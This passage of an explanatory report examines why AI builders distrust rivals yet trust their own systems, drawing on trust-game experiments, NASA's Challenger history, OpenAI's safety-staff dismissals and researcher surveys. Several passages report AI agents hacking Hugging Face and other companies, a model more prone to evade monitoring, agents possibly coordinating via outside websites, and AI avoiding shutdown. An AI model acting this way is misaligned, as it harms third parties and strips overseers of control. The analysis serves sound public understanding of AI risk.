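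Two chief executives who like and trust each other could therefore still lead companies that don't cooperate. But the pressure depends on what the group wants. In these experiments, the group gained money if its member competed. The employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a slower pace, and a chief executive who answered mainly to them might feel pressure in the opposite direction.

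### When distrust of a rival is accurate

In the first study of strangers, people expected 45 percent of their partners to repay trust, and 79 percent did. Expecting 45 percent of a group's members to cooperate would have been too generous in the equal-power version of Wildschut and Insko's game, where only 31 percent did. People who expect a rival group to compete are often right. But Wildschut and Insko measured expectations on scales such as honest to dishonest, so their experiment can't show whether distrust of groups is about right or still too strong.

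The gap between these figures also reflects how people understood the two games. In another pair of studies, Dunning and colleagues gave students a trust game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs. In the two studies, 63 and 56 percent of students chose to trust in the trust game, but only 31 and 36 percent made the equivalent choice in the prisoner's dilemma, although they expected only somewhat less cooperation from their partners. Many were puzzled to hear that the two games were largely the same. Other people, asked what the games resembled, compared the prisoner's dilemma to chess, poker and roulette, and the trust game to doing someone a favor.

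AI builders describe their situation as a race, which puts it in the first category. If they respond as the students did, calling it a race may make them less willing to cooperate. Dunning and colleagues mention experiments in which people cooperated more when a game was called the "Community Game" than when the same game was called the "Wall Street Game", but they add that results on such labels have been inconsistent.

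Companies also differ from laboratory groups in ways that could make them easier to trust. The students played once, anonymously, and could not make binding agreements, whereas AI companies deal with one another for years under their own names and can sign contracts and admit inspectors. Wildschut and Insko point out that over many rounds even a weak player can punish a stronger one for exploiting it. In the review of 130 comparisons, the gap between groups and individuals was smaller when the opponent answered each move in kind. A company that slowed down only as long as its rivals did would follow that strategy.

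In the same review, the gap was larger when groups reached decisions together, when participants could talk freely and when their interests conflicted sharply. All of this is true of AI companies, so a conversation between rival executives may do less good than one between two individuals. Cheating could also be worth billions of dollars and hard to see from outside.

The experiments support builders' doubt that a rival would follow if they slowed down alone and asked for nothing in return. But they are not evidence that no agreement could hold, because none tested an agreement with inspections and penalties.

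### Betrayal and bad luck

If people disliked only the risk of losing, they would accept the same odds from a person as from a roulette wheel. Bohnet and Zeckhauser tested this with the game in which only 29 percent of second players rewarded trust. The first player could take a sure $10 or gamble on getting either $15 or $8. Another person chose the gamble's outcome for some players, while a draw from an urn determined it for others.

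The researchers did not tell players the odds. They asked each first player for a minimum acceptable probability, meaning the lowest chance of getting the $15 at which the player would give up the sure $10. If the real chance was at least that high, the gamble went ahead. Otherwise the player took the $10. Under this rule, players had no reason to give a false answer. For someone with consistent preferences, the answer depends on how good or bad each outcome feels:

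minimum acceptable probability = (value of sure outcome − value of bad outcome) ÷ (value of good outcome − value of bad outcome)

A person who cared only about average winnings would answer (10 − 8) ÷ (15 − 8), or about 29 percent. The table shows the average answers.

| What decided the outcome | Average minimum acceptable probability | First players |
|---|---|---|
| Another person, who gained by betraying the first player | 54% | 31 |
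| Chance, with the same payments to a second person | 32% | 29 |
| Chance, with no second person | 37% | 25 |

The two answers about chance were too close to distinguish, so the payments to a second person do not explain the result. People wanted much better odds when someone could let them down on purpose. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this betrayal aversion: a person who is betrayed suffers from being let down as well as from the loss. By the formula, for someone who otherwise cares only about average winnings, betrayal would have to feel like losing roughly another $3.90 to raise the answer from 29 to 54 percent.

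The samples were small, but Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion*, found the same general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Bohnet and Zeckhauser discuss a rival explanation, that people may dislike handing control to someone else. They reply that in other experiments employers paid to punish workers who had let them down, which fits a dislike of betrayal better than a dislike of losing control.

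Either explanation could help account for the attitude Harari describes. A builder who sees an AI failure as an accident and a rival's cheating as a betrayal might accept worse odds from the AI. So might a builder who has some control over the AI, as people did over the forecasts they could adjust in the experiments, but none over the rival.

But betrayal aversion would be a poor reason to prefer the AI when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose the bad outcome in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game were a loss of $1,000 instead of a gain of $8. By the formula, a player would then need a 99.5 percent chance of a good outcome, and adding $3.90 to the loss for the pain of betrayal still gives 99.5 percent. Unless that pain grew with the stakes, a builder facing a possible catastrophe should demand almost the same odds from an AI as from a rival.

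### Evidence that people prefer to bet on a person

Other experiments have found the opposite of betrayal aversion. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, gave 75 Cornell students two decisions. Each student could hand $5 to another student, who might give back $10, and could also bet $5 on a draw from an urn with the same chance of winning $10. The students were told the real odds and knew that only one of the decisions would count.

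| Chance of getting $10 | Trusted the other student | Bet on the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54% | 29% |
| 80% | 70% | 78% |

At 46 percent, both choices lose money on average. Most students refused to bet on the urn, yet most trusted the person. At 80 percent, there was no reliable difference between the two choices. Better odds made students much more willing to bet on the urn, but the increase in trust was small enough to be due to chance.

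Dunning and colleagues ran an even more direct test by taking the choice away from the partner. When the partner could decide freely whether to repay, 67 percent of people handed over their money, but only 44 percent did when the partner had to flip a coin, even though the coin gave them slightly better odds of being repaid. People said keeping their money was less rude when a coin would decide.

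Fetchenhauer and Dunning think both sets of results may be right because the studies tested different situations. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked people under what conditions they would take part. The Cornell students already had a partner and had to say yes or no to that person. In a similar game, more than 60 percent handed over their money when they already had a partner, compared with about 35 percent when they would get one only after deciding to trust. People seem to dislike betrayal, but they seem to dislike showing distrust to a particular person even more.

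AI companies are closer to Bohnet and Zeckhauser's players. For example, when Anthropic said it would support a pause only if other labs joined, it was stating its terms before taking part. Politeness leads students to trust one another even when they doubt that their trust will be repaid, but it is unlikely to stop a company from doubting a competitor. That may leave AI companies with mostly the low expectations and the dislike of betrayal.

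### Machines as partners

Some researchers have replaced the second player in trust experiments with a computer or robot. Fetchenhauer and Dunning describe a 2006 study by Houser and colleagues in which people sent money either to a person or to a computer that decided arbitrarily how much to return. Participants' attitudes to risk predicted how they behaved with the computer, but not how much they trusted a person. They apparently saw sending money to the computer as a gamble, but didn't see trusting a person the same way.

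People also send less to a simulated partner than to a real one, according to *Trust games*. They may expect less back, or they may see no point in being generous to something that cannot enjoy the money. The amount sent does not show which reason applies.

Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2020), in *Trust in humans and robots*, made the comparison fairer by programming robots to repay as people had in earlier games. Participants invested about as much in the robots as in humans, but felt different social emotions toward them. This suggests that people do not always trust machines more or less than humans when the odds of repayment are the same.

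In nine experiments using several games, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021, *Algorithm exploitation*) found that people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones, but cooperated less with the AI and were more willing to exploit it. An AI builder could likewise trust a system to behave well and still treat it as a tool to exploit.

This evidence does not show that machines generally escape the distrust people feel toward one another. In the experiments on advice, people often preferred an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's, but those algorithms did not control the participants' money. When a partner decides whether to repay, the machine's advantage largely disappears. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment suggests that machines would regain the advantage if people regard a machine's failure as they regard an unlucky draw.

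### A company's AI and its competitor

The game closest to the builders' situation would make people choose between depending on a machine their own group had made and depending on a person from a rival group. None of the experiments described here offers that choice, because none includes both a machine and a rival group. The effects found in separate experiments may not combine to produce the strong preference for one's own machine that adding them together would predict. Group loyalty, for example, might extend to a machine the group had built, or it might make the group more afraid of a failure that would let the other side win.

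The research on groups applies best to AI builders. AI companies are groups with conflicting interests, their leaders answer to their own side, and the experiments measured the restraint that builders doubt their rivals will show. But the students in those experiments had only a few credits or pounds at stake, and most knew nothing about their opponents. Builders have watched their rivals for years, and many have worked for them. That could make their distrust more accurate than the students', though years of one-sided feedback could also make it harder to correct.

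The research on machines applies much less well to superintelligent AI. The computers in these games followed a fixed rule or made arbitrary choices and had nothing to gain by keeping the money, so players could reasonably treat them as a gamble. A superintelligent system might pursue its own goals, as Harari fears, and could then let its makers down for much the same reason a selfish partner would. A builder who judged it as leniently as bad luck would overlook this possibility, which is the most important one.

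If builders do think of their own AI as a gamble, they might at least pay close attention to evidence about how likely it is to fail. The Cornell students responded strongly to the odds when they bet on the urn, and much less when they decided whether to trust a person. Unlike the students, though, builders would have to work out the odds for themselves.

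## How does working inside an AI company affect confidence in its systems?

AI builders judge how far to trust their systems among colleagues who chose the same project, and many of them would lose money if it stopped. This can make a company too confident in its AI even if everyone there is honest. People who doubt a project are less likely to start it or stay with it, and those in charge may know less than their engineers about what can go wrong. Teams also get used to faults that have not yet hurt anyone. Yet staff often see problems before outsiders do, and some of the most alarming warnings of 2026 came from them.

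Much of the evidence comes from outside AI. It includes a mathematical model, the history of missiles and the space shuttle, and experiments with students. Most of what outsiders know about working in AI companies comes from resignations, dismissals and open letters, which overrepresent conflict.

### Who starts a project, and who stays

If any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person who thinks best of it decides whether it happens, and that person has probably overestimated its value. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse and illustrates it with the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced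 them. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose a planned AI system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and five developers estimate the risk independently. None of them is biased, but each makes a random error, typically of about 8 percentage points (the standard deviation of a bell curve). From lowest to highest, their five estimates would average 10.7, 16.0, 20.0, 24.0 and 29.3 percent. Statisticians know that the lowest of five such estimates falls 1.163 standard deviations below the truth on average, so:

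average lowest estimate = 20 − (1.163 × 8) ≈ 10.7 percent

If five developers are right on average about how dangerous a system is, but the most optimistic of them builds it first, that developer will typically think it about half as dangerous as it is.

The problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer would build the system if they put the risk below 10 percent. A single developer would have an 11 percent chance of building it by mistake. The chance that at least one developer does so is 43 percent with five developers and 89 percent with twenty.

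Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should ask what the project would be worth if everyone else able to do it had decided against it. With no other information, a developer who knew their estimate was the lowest of the five should add about 9 points to it. The same problem affects agreements that need everyone's consent. If a pause required all five developers to join, the one with the lowest estimate would be the most likely to refuse.

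AI companies don't fit the example exactly because their errors are not independent. They read the same research and hire one another's staff. If half the variance in the errors were common to all five developers, the lowest estimate would average 13.4 percent instead of 10.7. But all five could then be too optimistic, and comparing their estimates would not reveal the shared error.

In the model, a project also has the same value whoever carries it out, which many builders deny. People who join Anthropic because they agree with Amodei that the company lowers the overall risk may still think AI is very dangerous, so the company may select for confidence in its own methods rather than in AI.

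Departures can raise a company's average confidence further. If the most worried quarter of a large staff resigned, the average estimate among those who remained would fall from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent, even though nobody had changed their mind. This assumes that the staff's estimates were spread in the same way as the developers'.

OpenAI lost several prominent safety researchers in 2024. Jan Leike wrote after leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024). A group of former employees wrote that they had resigned because they lost trust in the company, according to Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned*. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Miles Brundage said he left partly because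 of limits on what he could publish.

These cases show that some worried people leave, but not whether they leave more often than their calmer colleagues. Many stayed. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees had signed that July's statement on pacing AI.

### Engineers and their managers

*Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, describes a pattern called the certainty trough. People who make a technology know its weaknesses and are fairly uncertain about it. Managers and users who are committed to it but do not do the technical work are more certain, and they form the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work. Opponents and people committed to a rival technology are the most uncertain.

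If AI companies follow this pattern, executives will be more confident in their company's models than its researchers are, and each company's leaders will trust their own AI more than a competitor's. Harari describes a similar attitude, though the people he met doubted their rivals' restraint rather than their technology.

Engineers and managers disagreed about how risky the space shuttle was. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. He wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA managers put it near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle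 missions and lost two shuttles. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate for such rockets below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Amodei's optimism.

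Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

NASA's managers were again far more confident than its engineers, as we would expect from MacKenzie's account. But Rocketdyne's engineers, who were closest to the work, put the risk about 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did. Their stake in the engine may have affected their estimate more than their closeness to it, or they may have known something reassuring. Feynman gathered some of these figures in informal interviews, so they cannot settle the question, but they give us reason not to assume that the makers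 of a technology always doubt it most.

Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who studied the makers of climate models, also thought that distance was too simple an explanation. In a comment on Inkstain's *Trusting the Models* (2006), Lahsen defended an earlier remark that modelers do not always keep a "healthy skepticism" toward their models, and added that the same is true of people who use models and theories in general. Lahsen's view is closer to what research on creator bias suggests.

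In AI, the division between managers and makers is less clear than at NASA. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are researchers themselves, and both have warned publicly about the dangers of AI. It's also less clear that the makers know best. Feynman observed that engineers usually test an engine's materials and parts before they assemble it, so they can find and fix faults early. The designers of the shuttle's main engine instead put it together all at once, which made faults hard to trace, and he thought nobody could be confident in it without understanding it in detail. Frontier models are more like the shuttle engine, because developers train a whole model and then try to find out what it does. Engineers may therefore have good reasons for doubt without being able to say exactly what will go wrong.

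### Getting used to warning signs

Challenger broke apart because hot gas leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Gas had eroded some of these rings on earlier flights, which the designers had not expected, but the shuttles came back safely and NASA kept flying.

People in an organization can gradually come to accept departures from the original design or rules, because each step looks reasonable compared with the one before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Nobody has to break a rule knowingly, and a newcomer might be alarmed by what everyone else considers routine.

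Feynman described how NASA officials talked themselves into accepting the damage. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut as deep as its full radius. Erosion on an earlier flight had reached a third of that depth, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge still stands, but its design has failed because the beam should not have cracked at all.

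The rules for the engine's turbine blades loosened in several steps. Under a NASA rule, engineers could approve an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice that long without failing. NASA later applied this rule to parts instead of whole engines. When cracks appeared in some blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit, which removed the margin. Defenders of the limit cited one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, but two others that ran at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, some argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, a definition by which no engine had ever failed.

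A run of successes made these arguments sound better than they were. The shuttle flew 24 times before the Challenger accident. Even if the risk had been 1 in 100 each time, there was a 79 percent chance that all 24 flights would return safely, so the record was little help in telling whether the engineers' or the managers' estimate was right. AI companies could make the same mistake by treating ten releases without a disaster as proof that the eleventh model was safe. The inference would be even weaker for AI, because each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

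One possible case of drift in AI is a decline in monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing, often by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Korbak and colleagues, who worked on this at OpenAI, wrote that the monitorability of frontier models is declining, and quoted Pachocki as calling it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had released its Astra model after acknowledging that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring. The release came weeks after the discovery that OpenAI's agents had hacked other companies.

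That was a senator's question, and OpenAI may have had a good answer. Relaxing a standard can also be sensible when engineers have learned that a fault is harmless. Feynman objected that NASA relaxed its standards without understanding the damage. Outsiders could detect drift at an AI company only if they knew what result the company had said in advance would stop a release, and whether it changed that rule after seeing the result. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that it does not always relax its standards.

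### When money depends on the answer

People who gain from a conclusion tend to find it more convincing. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe the best-known experiments on this in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Pairs of students read the file of a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One student in each pair represented the motorcyclist and the other represented the driver, and they tried to reach a settlement. Each student also predicted what a judge would award and earned a bonus if the prediction was accurate. Those on the motorcyclist's side predicted much higher awards than those on the driver's side, although both had read the same file.

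The bias depended partly on when students learned which side they were on. When they knew before reading the file, 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they found out afterward. Employees of an AI company are like the first group, because they always know which result would be good for their employer before they look at a safety test.

The sums in the experiments were tiny compared with those in AI. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that its first day of trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that price, a 0.001% stake would be worth $17.5 million. A larger financial stake does not necessarily create a larger bias, though, and staff would also suffer in any disaster their AI caused.

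Frank talk can also draw political criticism. Before the share sale, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). Amodei published his second essay on pacing AI anyway.

Warning the students about the bias did little to reduce it, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case brought the two sides' predictions much closer together. A company could similarly require every safety report to list ways its conclusion might be wrong.

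### The dismissals at OpenAI

Managers also become overconfident if staff stop bringing them bad news. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

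OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons for the firings (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The three researchers gave their own accounts in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies and on social media.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
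| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details and kept his superiors informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She still had access from recruiting work, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked company secrets, which he denied. All three denied giving The Information its September story about Astra's monitorability. They wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

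OpenAI rejects this, saying that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. METR declined to comment.

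These accounts don't establish who is right. A company with dangerous technology has good reason to protect its secrets, and dismissed employees have reason to describe their own conduct favorably. But the effect on the remaining staff may be the same either way. If they can't tell which rule their colleagues broke, the safest course is to say less, especially to outsiders.

One advantage of a large staff is that only one person needs to raise an alarm, but silence among employees would weaken that advantage. If five engineers notice the same fault and each independently has a 50 percent chance of reporting it, management has a 97 percent chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each engineer's chance to 10 percent, management's chance falls to 41 percent.

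The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, but nobody has published a measurement of that fear. They said OpenAI had encouraged open disagreement until the week they were fired. They asked the company to write clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would help whichever account is true.

### What keeps companies honest

Feynman found that one part of the shuttle program, the flight software group, had not let its standards slip. Programmers checked each new piece of software, then larger and larger combinations. A separate group then tested the finished product as a suspicious customer would. These final tests had found only about six errors, and everyone treated each one as very serious and studied how it had arisen. The software group belonged to the same agency as the people who accepted eroded O-rings, so NASA's culture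 did not make slipping standards inevitable. But managers had recently suggested cutting the software tests because they were expensive and the software had worked for so long.

AI companies have safety teams, but these are not always as independent as NASA's software checkers. IT Brew reported that when OpenAI set up a safety committee in 2024, its members included Altman, the chief scientist and several executives whose own teams it would judge. Altman later left the committee. Checking AI is also harder than checking flight software, because nobody can write out how a safe model should behave in every situation.

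Outside assessors are closer to NASA's suspicious customer. OpenAI says they provide "additional protections against self-confirmation". It let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, examine internal records for the Hugging Face investigation. Their published report revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, though they called the investigation brief. In September Altman promised to allow embedded evaluators, as Amodei had, and OpenAI said after the dismissals that it would keep that promise.

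Publishing risk reports also helps, because outsiders can question a weakness that a company admits in public. Because OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor, Blumenthal's office could ask in a letter why the company had released the model. But the reports help only with what a company chooses to reveal. In the same letter, the office asked why OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, even though researchers suggested the company had known about one such case by June.

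Staff can reveal information that their company does not. Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his resignation letter received more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support the same bill. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify before the City Council alongside representatives of large AI companies.

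The unilateralist's curse also applies to people who speak out. Among thousands of employees, the one who resigns with the gravest warning is probably more worried than most, so one resignation is weaker evidence about a company than hundreds of signatures. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice to defer to the group would have counted against Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They suggest that such a vote might also include the outsiders whom the secret affects. In the case of AI, those outsiders would include nearly everyone.

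Coxon's resignation drew attention to the danger, but it also left Anthropic with one fewer doubter. Embedded evaluators could avoid that trade-off, because they can stay close to the work without owning shares or depending on the company for a career. They would still need the company's permission, unless a law or an agreement with other companies required the company to admit them.

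## How dangerous do AI researchers think AI is?

Surveys also reach AI researchers who have never spoken out. In the best-known one, the typical AI researcher gave about a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Typical answers in other groups range from about 0.1 percent to about 50 percent, depending largely on whom the organizers asked. All these surveys asked about AI in general, so they are better evidence of how worried researchers are than of whether builders trust their own systems.

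### Where the 5 percent comes from

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 of them took part, or 15 percent of those with a working address. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

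| How likely is it that … | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causes this? | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| future AI advances cause this within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41 and 51 percent of participants put the risk at 10 percent or more. The well-known 5 percent figure is the median of widely varying estimates, and few researchers would call it a consensus.

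The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. People asked about the risk of extinction from losing control of AI gave higher figures than those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the second risk includes the first. Naming a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, a difference of a few points between two surveys may come only from their wording.

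Two of the questions had also been asked in 2022, and the median answers were the same. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and researchers moved their forecast of when machines would be able to outperform people at every task from 2060 to 2047, but they didn't rate AI as more dangerous. They may have had a settled view of the danger, or they may have found 5 percent a comfortable way to say "unlikely but possible".

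AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote that the results should be out soon, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) still used the 2023 figures for comparison.

Those figures are old for AI. In 2023 the participants expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. Three years later, the mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cited a *Le Monde* headline about OpenAI's latest results, "They have annihilated my field of research". Researchers who misjudged the pace this badly may also have changed their minds about the danger.

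### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, participants had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task, which not every researcher takes for granted. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how AI would wipe people out.

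The assumption that Dietterich singles out is in a separate question about the long-run effects of such a machine, where the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent. The three questions in the table don't include that assumption, and their medians were as high or higher, so it can't explain the result. His broader complaint is harder to answer. Someone who has never thought about extinction may feel they should give a number above zero when asked about it, and two people who both answer 5 percent may have different disasters in mind if the question doesn't specify a mechanism.

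Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment on the American public, people who answered with a percentage gave a median risk of extinction from AI of 5 percent. Another group first read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

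In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would write 0 or 1 percent, not 5. She adds that only one study has found this effect, and that AI researchers are used to numbers. Her reply is convincing for people who already had an estimate in mind, but less so for those who made one up on the spot. Only about 10 percent of participants had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts varied the wording of its questions but always asked for a percentage, so its own checks can't show whether that format affected the answers.

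AI Impacts has a stronger defense against the charge that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered $50. About 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end of the survey. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median answer would still be 5 percent. The median was also 5 percent among people who had thought little or not at all about the subject, so the result did not come from committed activists.

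Most of the people invited never replied, though. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that other busy senior people would too. She was at least partly right, since researchers with 1,000 or more citations were only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee. People who worked in industry were only 61 percent as likely, so AI builders were underrepresented in the survey that people most often quote about their field.

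### A chief worry is not a probability

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3 percent named a threat to human existence. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent, followed by misuse at 10 percent and misinformation at 9 percent. Another 4 percent named alignment and control.

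This does not contradict the 5 percent, although Karanam presents it as a corrective to headlines about extinction. Researchers can worry most about another problem and still think there is some chance of extinction. When participants in the AI Impacts survey rated 11 possible problems, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem. The same group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent or more.

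Still, it is odd that so few people named extinction. A 5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths, which is far worse than most of the harms on the London team's list. Someone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first. Most researchers apparently don't, either because they give more weight to harms already happening or because they don't take their own 5 percent estimate very seriously.

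The London survey has weaknesses too. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4 percent, and the team had to sort the answers into categories by hand. It put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk. It put a worry about high-stakes decisions by AI that might not be aligned with human interests under alignment and control, though some of the people in that category may have feared the same disaster.

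### How much researchers know about AI safety

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people, mostly academics, about ideas from AI safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent responded. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

Many of the researchers surveyed knew little about the arguments for danger. One of the best known is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to do certain things, such as avoid being switched off. Only 21 percent knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared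 with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from ignorance of the research. But people may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship program, which may have strengthened the link between knowing the research and worrying about AI. Field also gave each participant a short text to read, and even those who read warnings about advanced AI changed their views little, if at all. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

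The survey also compared people in different jobs. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
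| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were a little more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but a little less likely to think an off switch would always work. At most 18 participants worked in industry and 10 in safety research, so only the difference between safety researchers and everyone else is large enough to take seriously.

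Larger surveys found no clear difference between industry and academia. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent in both groups, and in the London survey, both were about equally likely to name extinction as their chief worry. This counts against the idea that working in industry makes people complacent about AI. But "industry" includes a bank's data scientists as well as OpenAI's staff, and none of these surveys reports separate figures for frontier AI companies.

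### People who already worry about extinction

In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on threats to humanity's survival surveyed its attendees beforehand, most of them leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who agreed to share their answers estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose its power before 2100, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. Nine put the chance at 70 percent or more. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median in the AI Impacts survey.

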